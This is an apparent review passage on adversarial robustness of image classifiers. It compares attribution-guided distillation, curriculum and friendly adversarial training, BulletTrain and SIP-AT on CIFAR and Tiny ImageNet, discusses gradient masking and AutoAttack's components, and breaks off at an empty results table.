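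*Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) enforces the restriction literally by removing the background pixels, so an attacker has nothing there to change. This requires an outline of the object in every image. The experiments assumed that these outlines were available, so their results are an upper limit on what the approach could achieve. Sarkar and colleagues' student still receives the whole image and must learn to disregard the background, which is a much weaker protection.

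Relying on something other than the object may not make a network fragile. In *Explicit Tradeoffs*, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the colour partly predicted the class. When the test images had the same tints, networks trained with a more predictive tint were more accurate under attack, and the improvement was up to four times as large as on clean images. The example is artificial, and the tint covers the object as well as the background, but it shows that a cue can be irrelevant to the object and still hard for an attacker to disrupt.

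### Phase 1: matching class-score gradients

Sarkar and colleagues call phase 1 "alignment". It needs a robust teacher, and they tried two kinds for each CIFAR dataset. They trained the first kind with PGD-7 on the student's own dataset. They trained the second with PGD-7 on a different dataset (Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100), then taught it the new classes with clean images.

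The student is a wide ResNet trained to minimise the same kind of loss as in IGAM, L + λ_adv L_adv + λ_diff L_diff. L_adv comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish the student's gradients from the teacher's, and L_diff is the squared distance between the two gradients for the same image. The main difference is that phase 1 matches the gradients of a class score, while IGAM matches those of the classification loss.

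*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* implies that, with this choice, a student could imitate the teacher's maps without becoming more robust, by adding the same function of the image to every class score. Matching the gradient of the loss prevents this.

Nothing in phase 1 prevents the trick, but the student evidently didn't rely entirely on it, since after phase 1 it was about as robust as a network trained with PGD-7.

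### Phase 2: keeping only the strongest pixels

Phase 2, which Sarkar and colleagues call refinement, changes both the student's gradient and the teacher's attribution map used in the comparison. It replaces the gradient of the student's class score with the gradient of its loss. FGSM and PGD use the loss gradient, so controlling it is more direct. In the teacher's attribution map, the procedure keeps the strongest k percent of the pixels and sets the rest to zero. The student continues to train with both matching losses while k falls in stages, so it has to concentrate its gradient on fewer and fewer pixels.

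A picture with only ten pixels can show what the mask does. A truck covers pixels 3 to 6, and the rest is background. Leaving out the signs, let the teacher's map be

(0.10, 0.40, 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05, 0.15)

At k = 50 the procedure keeps the five largest values and the target becomes

(0, 0.40, 0.90, 0, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0, 0, 0)

Suppose the student's loss gradient starts out identical to the teacher's full map. The table gives the gradient's squared distance from the target at each stage. The last column gives the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts for an FGSM attack of size ε when the student matches the target exactly.

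| k | Pixels set to zero | Squared distance | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0 | 4.10ε |
| 90 | 9 | 0.0025 | 4.05ε |
| 70 | 1, 9, 10 | 0.035 | 3.80ε |
| 50 | 1, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 0.165 | 3.30ε |

The mask keeps background pixels 2 and 7, which lie right next to the truck, and drops pixel 4, which might be part of a plain door, so it doesn't match the truck's outline. The procedure also keeps the same percentage of pixels in every image, whatever the size of the object. If a small plane in the sky covered a tenth of the picture, most of the pixels kept at k = 50 would be sky. A frog that filled the frame would lose nearly half of its pixels.

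The mask removes the weakest pixels, which help the attacker least, so removing half of the pixels at k = 50 lowers the predicted rise in the loss by only about 20 percent. Keeping only the truck's four pixels would lower the rise by about a third, to 2.70ε.

An experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that matching the loss gradient works at all. They first tried to align the loss gradient with the image's edges, but the network's gradients became neither smooth nor image-like, and it didn't become robust. Their edge loss made a vision transformer moderately robust only when they used the gradient of the class score instead. This may be why it helps to start with phase 1, which gives the student sensible gradients before phase 2 shapes its loss gradient. A teacher's map also contains much more information than an edge map, so the failure is only weak evidence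 against phase 2.

For Tiny ImageNet, Sarkar and colleagues ran phase 1 for 100 epochs and phase 2 for 15 epochs at each value of k, down to 50. The two matching losses had weights of 2 and 10 in phase 1, and 2 and 50 in phase 2. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during phase 1 and to 0.0001 during phase 2. They used small batches of 16 images for Tiny ImageNet and 32 for the CIFAR datasets. The best value of k was also 50 on CIFAR-10, but 70 on CIFAR-100. The paper is inconsistent about whether k starts at 100 or 90, but judging by the table, the first 10 percent of pixels hardly matter.

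### Does the mask restrict the attacker?

A per-pixel budget lets the attacker change every pixel, so Sarkar and colleagues' claim that phase 2 limits the set of pixels an attacker can use can't be literally true. For example, if the gradient entry is 0.0001 for a background pixel and 0.9 for a pixel on the truck, FGSM moves both by the full 8 levels because it uses only the signs. The mask could still help by making the changes to the background useless to the attacker.

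Sarkar and colleagues attacked the student with FGSM and PGD-20 after each phase and displayed the difference between each attacked image and the original. The perturbations look sparser after phase 2, which they take as a sign that the restriction works. This is plausible for PGD, because a pixel whose gradient changes sign from step to step can end up close to its original value. It is slightly odd for FGSM, which leaves a pixel unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero or if the pixel is already as dark or bright as it can be. Gradients of exactly zero are unusual in a healthy network and can cause gradient masking.

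A more basic problem, as with gradient penalties, is that training controls the gradient only at the clean image. Consider a two-pixel classifier in which x₁ lies on a cat and x₂ lies in the background, with the score

z = x₁ − 0.54 − 40(x₂ − 0.4)²

The classifier answers "cat" when z is positive. At the image (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.06 and its derivative with respect to the background pixel x₂ is zero, so the map is perfect, with all the attribution on the cat pixel x₁. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM does not change x₂ and darkens x₁ to 0.55, which leaves the score positive at 0.01. But changing only x₂, from 0.4 to 0.45, lowers the score to −0.04 and fools the classifier. The background is therefore the better place to attack, even though the map gives it no importance.

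Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, studied this problem in networks that learn from human explanations. A person marks the parts of an image that should not matter, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and training penalises the input gradient there. Phase 2 is very similar, but uses the teacher's map instead of a person's marks.

The main proof is for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that fits smooth curves to data. Even if such a model has zero slope in the irrelevant direction at every training point, changing the irrelevant feature still changes its output, and larger changes have a larger effect. The only way to keep this effect small is to make the model very smooth everywhere, which can reduce accuracy. In an experiment, a three-layer network was trained on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position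 should have mattered. With the gradient penalty, the decision boundary was vertical at every training point but curved between them. It straightened only when a strong penalty on the weights was added.

How far this applies to Sarkar and colleagues' student depends on how smooth the student is. Heo and colleagues wanted to stop networks from using misleading cues, and didn't test adversarial examples within a small budget. The gradient has less room to change within a box of 8/255 than between distant training points. Copying a robust teacher's gradients also tends to make a student's loss more nearly linear, though in Shao and colleagues' tests of KDIGA it did so less than training on attacks did.

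As a remedy, Heo and colleagues suggest running PGD on the irrelevant pixels alone and training the network to give the right answer anyway, which controls its behaviour across the whole range of changes. This brings back the multi-step attack that a non-iterative method is supposed to avoid. They also found that the attack struggles to find the worst change when there are very many irrelevant pixels. Combining the attack with the gradient penalty worked best and made 20 to 90 percent fewer errors than earlier methods. Penalising the gradient at clean images therefore helps, but it seems to work better as a supplement to an attack than as a replacement for one.

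More recently, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) also concludes that saliency is a poor signal to optimise, citing findings that saliency methods are unreliable. Its method trains the network so that its explanations also stay stable, and the paper reports 20 percent fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods.

### Results on three datasets

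The method may still work well in practice, and Sarkar and colleagues report very good results. The figures are percentages, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.90 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher-guided, both phases | 90.63 | 59.59 | 54.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 | 60.4 | 23.5 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher-guided, both phases | 69.88 | 28.32 | – |
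| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 30.65 | 6.81 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 38.51 | 13.48 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | IGAM | 54.26 | 10.12 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Teacher-guided, both phases | 61.37 | 18.38 | – |

The student beats PGD-7 training in every column. On CIFAR-10, it gains 3 points of clean accuracy and 13.7 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20, which is striking because adversarial training normally trades clean accuracy for robustness. The robust accuracy lead shrinks to 10.7 points under AutoAttack, which is still large.

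However, as with MixACM, the comparison with a PGD-7 network from 2017 makes the method look better than it is. In Awais and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, AWP was slightly more robust under AutoAttack than this method's student, though less accurate on clean images. MixACM's student did about as well as this method's on both measures.

The Tiny ImageNet baselines are weaker still. The adversarially trained network had only 30.65 percent clean accuracy, although it was larger than the student. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with weight averaging reached 19.8 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under AutoAttack, with the smaller ResNet-18. This is higher than the student's 18.38 percent under PGD-20, an easier attack. The recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but the student seems unlikely to be much more robust than a well-trained PGD network. Its clean accuracy of 61.37 percent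 is more impressive than its robustness.

### How much depends on the teacher

The student that reached 59.59 percent had a teacher trained with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10. When Sarkar and colleagues instead used the teacher trained with PGD-7 on Tiny ImageNet and then on clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 46.60 percent.

This is the most informative of the experiments, because 46.60 percent is only 0.7 points more than PGD-7 training gives and 1.5 points more than the 45.1 percent that IGAM reached with a Tiny ImageNet teacher. With comparable teachers, then, the two phases and shrinking mask improve very little on IGAM. The large lead appears only when someone has already run full adversarial training on the target dataset.

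Sarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the maps. In the examples they show, maps from students of the CIFAR-10 teacher follow the objects more clearly than maps from students of the other kind of teacher. This fits their theory but fits other explanations equally well. A teacher adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 has learned which features of CIFAR-10 images are reliable, and its gradients may pass this information to the student whether or not they look like the object to a person. The same doubt applies to Noack and colleagues' experiments with maps from a robust network.

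It is also strange that the student does so much better than its teacher. The teacher had the same kind of training as the PGD-7 network in the table, which has 45.90 percent accuracy under PGD-20, and the student only copies the teacher's gradients on clean images. IGAM's students never did much better than PGD-7 training. The paper doesn't really explain the lead of nearly 14 points, though a student can surpass its teacher, and this one also learns from labels and a second source of information.

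### What each phase contributes

Sarkar and colleagues also tested the student after phase 1 alone. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Phase 1 only | 88.7 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 49.7 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both phases | 90.6 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
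| CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 | 60.4 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Phase 1 only | 62.4 | 36.2 | 31.0 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both phases | 69.9 | 43.7 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 28.3 |

Phase 1 by itself roughly matches PGD-7 training, as IGAM does. The paper concludes that phase 1 is already more robust than standard adversarial training, but this holds only on CIFAR-10, by about a point under PGD-20, and not on CIFAR-100 under the strongest attack in the table, where phase 1 scores 22.81 percent and PGD-7 training scores 23.5 percent. The student is 7 points ahead on CIFAR-100 under FGSM, but its lead shrinks with every additional attack step and is gone by the twentieth.

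Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes in phase 2. On CIFAR-10, this phase raises accuracy under PGD-20 by 12.6 points and clean accuracy by 2 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 5.5 points under PGD-20 and 7.5 points in clean accuracy. These gains are surprisingly large for a mask that removes the weakest half of the map on CIFAR-10 and the weakest 30 percent on CIFAR-100.

The mask may not account for all of the improvement, because other things also change between the phases. The student switches to matching the loss gradient. If the CIFAR settings followed the same pattern as those for Tiny ImageNet, it also trained for many more epochs, with a learning rate up to ten times lower than at the end of phase 1 and five times the weight on one of the matching losses. A lower learning rate late in training often improves accuracy by itself. Isolating the mask's effect would require running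 phase 2 for the same number of epochs with k fixed at 100, so that the student matches the teacher's complete map throughout. Sarkar and colleagues did try training phase 2 at the final value of k from the start, but this tests the effect of the gradual schedule, not of the mask.

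## What does a curriculum add?

A curriculum is a training schedule that starts with an easy task and makes it harder. Phase 2 of the teacher-guided method is a curriculum because the student copies a steadily shrinking part of the teacher's attribution map. Most other curricula in this field are used in adversarial training, where the attack gets stronger over time. They can save computation, since a weak attack usually takes fewer steps. Shrinking the map doesn't save computation, because the software has to compute the whole map before it can discard the weakest pixels.

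### Shrinking the map gradually or all at once

To measure what the gradual schedule adds, Sarkar and colleagues also ran phase 2 of training with k, the percentage of pixels kept, fixed at its final value. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Phase 1 only | 88.7 | 56.71 | 47.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Phase 2, k fixed at 50 | 89.5 | 64.77 | 57.93 |
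| CIFAR-10 | Phase 2, k falling to 50 | 90.6 | 67.84 | 59.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | Phase 1 only | 62.4 | 36.21 | 22.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | Phase 2, k fixed at 70 | 68.6 | 41.65 | 27.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | Phase 2, k falling to 70 | 69.9 | 43.71 | 28.32 |

On CIFAR-10, phase 2 as a whole adds 12.6 points under PGD-20, and the gradual schedule accounts for only 1.7 of them. On CIFAR-100, the schedule accounts for 0.8 of the 5.5 points added. So most of the method's robustness comes from something other than the curriculum in its title.

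Even these small gains are uncertain. The gradual version trains for 15 epochs at each of five values of k, from 90 to 50, for a total of 75 epochs. Sarkar and colleagues kept the other settings the same for the fixed version, but they don't say whether it trained for 75 epochs or 15. If it was 15, the gradual version's longer training might explain the whole difference. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and a difference of 0.8 points could well be chance.

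Several other parts of the recipe matter more. Dropping the phase 1 losses during phase 2 lowered accuracy under PGD-20 to 55.84 percent on CIFAR-10 and 24.45 percent on CIFAR-100. Training without the discriminators gave 54.83 percent on CIFAR-10, and training without the squared distance between gradients gave 41.43 percent. The squared distance therefore contributed more than the discriminators, unlike in IGAM, where the discriminator provided most of the robustness.

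The starting point matters too. Phase 2 ended at 51.10 percent when it began from a PGD-7 network, 8.5 points lower than when it began from the phase 1 student. This is odd, because the two starting networks were about equally robust. Sarkar and colleagues say that phase 1 prepares the student for phase 2, which mostly restates the result.

### How the value of k was chosen

Sarkar and colleagues don't explain why the best k was 50 on CIFAR-10 but 70 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, including five kinds of tree, and telling them apart may require more of the picture. PGD-7 training also produces a much less accurate network on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so a teacher trained that way may rank the pixels less reliably. The difference may also be partly noise.

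They also seem to have chosen k on the test images. They picked it by accuracy under PGD-20, tried five weights for the squared distance in the same way, and mention no separate validation set. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 59 percent has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so taking the best of some 25 related settings could inflate the result by up to a point or so. That is far too little to explain the gain from phase 2, but it is about the size of the gain from the schedule. The comparison also favours the schedule because the fixed version used the value of k that worked best for the gradual version, and a different value might have suited it better.

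### Adding attack steps

An obvious way to start adversarial training gently is to use fewer attack steps. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divides training into lessons. Lesson 0 uses clean images, lesson 1 uses a one-step attack, and so on up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. A lesson ends when validation accuracy has not improved for ten epochs. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack used so far. If all eight lessons took equally long, the average attack would have 3.5 steps, and training would take 9 passes per batch instead of 16.

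Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this basic version shortens training but doesn't improve robustness. Their ResNet-50 had 41.1 percent accuracy against a large collection of attacks, compared with 45.4 percent for PGD-7 training. This was partly due to forgetting. On SVHN, the network had nearly perfect accuracy against a six-step attack after lesson 7, but less than 10 percent after lesson 9.

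Mixing attacks of every strength used so far into each batch stopped the forgetting but gave the network almost no protection against longer attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 73.4 percent accuracy against attacks of up to seven steps, but only 2.9 percent against the full collection of attacks. Cai and colleagues then rounded each pixel of the test images to one of 16 brightness levels, and accuracy rose to 65.9 percent.

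A jump from 2.9 to 65.9 percent looks a lot like gradient masking. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient, and Cai and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can easily break rounding when it is the only defence. They did include attacks made on other networks, which don't need these gradients. But in another group's later test on a wide network, their method kept only 46.06 percent accuracy under PGD-20, almost the same as PGD-7 training.

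### Controlling the strength of each example

That test comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, because the same number can produce a strong example from one image and a weak one from another. They measure instead how much the attack has left to gain. If g is the input gradient at the attacked image x + δ, their criterion is

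c = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

The first term is the most that any perturbation in the box could add to the loss if the loss kept its current slope, and the second is what the current perturbation adds. For the two-pixel cat classifier at (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.05, c is 0.158 before the attack. Darkening only the first pixel by 0.05 lowers c to 0.075. Brightening the second pixel as well lowers it to zero, which means the attack is finished.

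During training, PGD stops perturbing an image once c falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the threshold starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by epoch 100 of 120. Images therefore get weak attacks early on and the full ten steps at the end.

The motivation was an experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, which made the final network more robust. Counted in passes, this also takes about 14 percent less computation than PGD-10 training. Continuing with FGSM for much longer probably wouldn't be safe, since catastrophic overfitting began after about 20 epochs in Pan's experiment.

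Friendly adversarial training needs no threshold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, stop the attack on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, or after up to three further steps. If the network first labels a cat as a dog at step 3 of 10, running all 10 steps would push the image further into the dog class, where it would be hard to fit. As the network becomes robust, the attack needs more steps to cause a misclassification, so the examples get harder automatically. Most of the savings in computation therefore come early in training.

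The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide network and a test budget of 8/255. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| More steps per lesson | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Falling threshold on c | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.0 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

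The falling threshold raises accuracy by 3 points under PGD-20 but by only half a point with the C&W loss. Friendly training at the usual budget adds 2 points of clean accuracy and hardly any robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean images, but ordinary training of such a network gives about 95 percent, 6 points more than friendly training.

Friendly training did much worse in a later comparison, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025). With friendly training, their wide network kept 24.2 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 45.5 percent with PGD-10 training. Sarkar and colleagues' results table lists friendly training at 53.51 percent under AutoAttack but 49.86 percent under PGD-20. AutoAttack should lower accuracy more than PGD-20, so the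 two figures presumably belong to different networks.

ATES also stops the attack early, but it limits how hard the examples can be with a difficulty parameter that rises during training. Sitawarin (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, designed it partly because a network trained with a large budget from the start can end up giving every image the same label. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *SAT*, attribute the benefit of a curriculum to a smoother loss.

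According to Sarkar and colleagues' table, ATES reached 55.06 percent accuracy under PGD-20 and 50.72 percent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using a slightly larger network than theirs. On CIFAR-100 it reached 28.05 percent under PGD-20. The teacher-guided student scored only 0.3 points higher on that test, and would have scored lower than ATES without the gradual schedule. The student's main advantage on CIFAR-100 is its clean accuracy, which is 7 points higher.

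### Dropout scheduling for one-step training

One-step attacks can't be strengthened by adding steps, so Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, change the network during training instead. They apply dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's activations at each update to reduce overfitting, after every non-linear layer. The share starts high and falls linearly to zero. If it started at 50 percent and reached zero halfway through training, it would be 25 percent after a quarter of the training. This reverses the usual order of a curriculum, because dropout hinders the network less as training goes on.

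They chose this schedule after tracking the ratio of the loss on FGSM examples to the loss on the corresponding clean images. In one-step training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then dropped below 1 after about 2,000 updates. From then on, the attack made the images easier to classify, as in catastrophic overfitting. With a multi-step attack, the ratio rose and stayed high.

Dropout in its usual place, after the fully connected layers near the output, didn't help. Dropout throughout the network helped, but a fixed dropout rate was hard to choose because too much dropout prevented the network from learning and too little let it overfit. The schedule avoids the need for a single right rate.

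Sarkar and colleagues list the method's accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 as 45.66 percent, compared with 47.30 percent for PGD-7 training. Its clean accuracy is 82.01 percent, 5 points lower than that of PGD-7 training. These results are respectable for a method that takes 4 passes per batch. One weakness is that dropout is no longer applied in the later part of training, so nothing in the schedule prevents a late collapse.

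Timing also mattered in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which studies one-step training against attacks that change only a few pixels. Its method includes replacing the usual labels with softer ones that spread some probability over other classes. Switching to these at epoch 50, when the learning rate was already fairly low, worked better than switching at epoch 30 or 70. This comparison of only three epochs is weak evidence for a general rule.

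### Attacking only the images near the boundary

A curriculum that starts with weak attacks saves computation mostly at the beginning. BulletTrain can save it throughout training, by attacking some images more than others. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, divide each batch into three groups:

- **Outliers:** the network already misclassifies the clean image.
- **Boundary images:** the network classifies the clean image correctly but the attacked one wrongly.
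- **Robust images:** the network classifies both correctly.

In a test on MNIST, PGD-7 training gave 90.6 percent robust accuracy. Leaving out the attack on robust images lowered this to 89.2 percent at best, while leaving it out on outliers raised robust accuracy by one percentage point. Without the attack on boundary images, accuracy never exceeded 40 percent.

The groups depend on the result of the attack, so BulletTrain has to predict them beforehand. It can easily identify outliers from the network's predictions on clean images. Among the remaining images, it treats those with the most confident predictions as robust, and estimates how many there should be from the network's recent accuracy under attack. Boundary images then get ten attack steps, robust images up to two, and outliers none.

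On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, an average of 28 percent of images were boundary images, 54 percent were robust and 18 percent were outliers. The average number of steps was therefore 0.28 × 10 + 0.54 × 2 ≈ 3.9. Adding one for the weight update gives 4.9, compared with 11 for the full attack, so training should be about 2.3 times faster, and Hua and colleagues measured 2.2. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.35 percent, compared with 56.61 for plain TRADES, and clean accuracy was a percentage point higher. Under PGD-100 with ten restarts, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

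Choosing which images to attack also worked better than weakening the attack on all of them. A three-step attack on every image made training 2.5 times faster and reached 53.52 percent. BulletTrain with five steps for boundary images made it 2.7 times faster and reached 56.17 percent.

BulletTrain offers the clearest saving in computation among these methods, but it still uses a multi-step attack and takes more than twice the computation of one-step training. It can also be combined with other losses. Combining it with MART, a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, made training 1.9 times faster and raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

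BulletTrain and friendly training both apply little or no attack to images the network already gets wrong. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution with hard images. In its model, a linear classifier trained on more hard examples becomes more accurate on clean hard images but less accurate on attacked ones. When the attack can't fool the network on an image, friendly training still runs all its attack steps, so it needs more computation as the network improves, whereas BulletTrain runs at most two steps.

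### Leaving the salient pixels alone

Redgrave and Czajka's method, SIP-AT, combines the two things that these methods vary, the attack and the set of pixels, but has no schedule. It runs an ordinary PGD-10 attack on CIFAR images, then sets the perturbation to zero on the most important pixels. It uses an already robust network to find these pixels, taking the smallest set that accounts for half of the gradient's total magnitude. SIP-AT therefore saves no attack steps, and it also needs a robust network.

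Like phase 2, SIP-AT lets the network stay sensitive to the object while making it ignore changes elsewhere. But it trains on actual changes to the pixels outside the object, much as Heo and colleagues recommended, so it tests fairly directly whether this kind of selective robustness protects a network when the attacker can change every pixel.

PART, a 2024 method, does the opposite and reduces the attack on the unimportant pixels. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at three budgets.

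| Network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 74.4 | 68.3 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-18 | PART | 80.0 | 75.3 | 58.8 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-18 | SIP-AT | 82.3 | 77.7 | 60.2 | 35.1 |
| Wide ResNet | PGD-10 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| Wide ResNet | PART | 78.5 | 73.9 | 57.2 | 33.8 |
| Wide ResNet | SIP-AT | 86.1 | 81.3 | 63.0 | 36.5 |

SIP-AT improved clean accuracy on both networks, but on the wide network it was 9 points less robust than PGD training at the standard budget. Its lead on ResNet-18 is less meaningful than it seems because PGD training scored only 28.4 percent there, which is very low. Even the plain version of PGD training reached 44.3 percent in Pan and Yao's benchmark. On CIFAR-100, SIP-AT was less robust than PGD training at 8/255 with both networks.

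Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets matter more because people are unlikely to notice the changes. In their survey of 330 people, participants detected changes of 8/255 in bird photographs more than 80 percent of the time, but did poorly at 1/255. At 1/255, SIP-AT beats PGD training on both networks, though by only a point on the wide one.

On the bird photographs, a ResNet-50 had 57.2 percent clean accuracy with computed maps and 52.3 percent with outlines drawn by people. Neither version was very robust, with accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 of 1.6 percent for the computed maps and 5.0 percent for the human outlines. The computed maps sometimes included objects such as a hummingbird feeder, which helps to identify the bird but gives an attacker another target.

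PART and SIP-AT weaken the attack on opposite parts of the image, yet on ResNet-18 they ended within 0.3 points of each other at 8/255, and on the wide network both fell far behind training with the full attack. If the choice of pixels made a network robust, one of them should have done much better than the other. A simpler explanation is that both make the attack weaker overall, which raises clean accuracy in most of these tests and lowers robustness when training with the full attack works well.

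## Do the reported robust accuracies survive stronger attacks?

For several attack-free methods, the main evidence of robustness is accuracy under PGD-20. PGD follows the input gradient, and these methods train that same gradient, so a good score may only mean that training has made the gradient useless to an attacker. AutoAttack depends much less on the gradient of the loss, and results under it differ widely between methods. JARN, which trains a network's gradients to look like photographs, keeps almost no robustness. The teacher-guided student keeps most of its robustness, falling from 59.59 percent under PGD-20 to 54.71 percent under AutoAttack, but Sarkar and colleagues didn't try an attack designed for their method.

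### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because there is no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or because there is one but the gradient doesn't lead to it. The second case is called gradient masking, and it looks the same as real robustness in a table of robust accuracies.

One cause is an overconfident network, such as the two-pixel cat classifier with its weights and constant multiplied by 100. At the image (0.6, 0.4), the gradient of its loss is (p − 1) · (400, −300), where p, the predicted probability of "cat", is 0.000000002 below 1. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the software rounds p to 1 and computes a gradient of zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM does not alter the image, even though the change (−0.05, +0.05) would fool the classifier. Dividing the score by 100 before the attack restores the original gradient without changing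 any predicted class.

Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD barely harmed the original network, but did much more damage after they divided the class scores by a constant. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 40.22 percent, while PGD with the usual loss reduced it only to 78.94 percent.

Ordinary networks have the problem too, on a small scale. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 0.25 percent of the images survived PGD-10 but none survived AutoAttack. The average L1 norm of the gradient was 3,021 for the images that PGD-10 broke and 0.030 for the survivors, so PGD-10 probably failed on most of the survivors because it lacked a usable gradient. Robust networks also have small gradients, so a small gradient alone is weak evidence of the problem.

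Any defence can mask gradients, as catastrophic overfitting shows for one-step adversarial training. The risk is greater for methods that train the gradient directly, because a misleading gradient can still give a low loss. A network can have a small gradient, or one with the desired pattern, at the training images and still misclassify images that differ from them by a few brightness levels per pixel. PGD training at least trains the network to correctly classify the images that the attack finds.

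### Simple checks

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Several of their checks need nothing more than an ordinary PGD attack and some patience:

- Adding steps should eventually stop lowering accuracy. If accuracy is still falling, the attack hasn't finished and the figure is too high.
- A multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, since it can correct its course.
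- An attack that uses the network's own gradients should do more damage than one that uses no gradients or one made for a different network. If it doesn't, the gradients are misleading.
- Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

Failing a check is a clear warning, but a network can pass them all and still be fragile. Croce and Hein found that even papers whose authors tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. They blamed attacks that need tuning for each new defence, so they designed AutoAttack to work without that tuning.

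### AutoAttack's four parts

Two parts of AutoAttack are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget to cross the box quickly. It runs for 100 steps and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size didn't change at that check.

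The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses the ordinary training loss, with the weakness described above. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid it, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form this is

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score among the wrong ones, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, whereas the ordinary loss would become so flat that its gradient vanished. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

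The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It uses the gradients of the class scores to estimate where the boundary with another class lies and moves towards it. Because it doesn't use the gradient of the loss, it is less likely to fail when the network is overconfident.

Square Attack, the fourth part, uses no gradients. It picks a random square in the image, pushes the pixels there to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the class scores move toward a misclassification. It gets 5,000 attempts per image. Random search is inefficient, so Square Attack normally lowers accuracy less than the other attacks do. When it lowers accuracy more, the network's gradients must be misleading the other attacks.

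The table gives Croce and Hein's results for six CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of about 8/255. All figures are percentage accuracies, and the last column is AutoAttack's combined result.

| Network | APGD, usual loss | APGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
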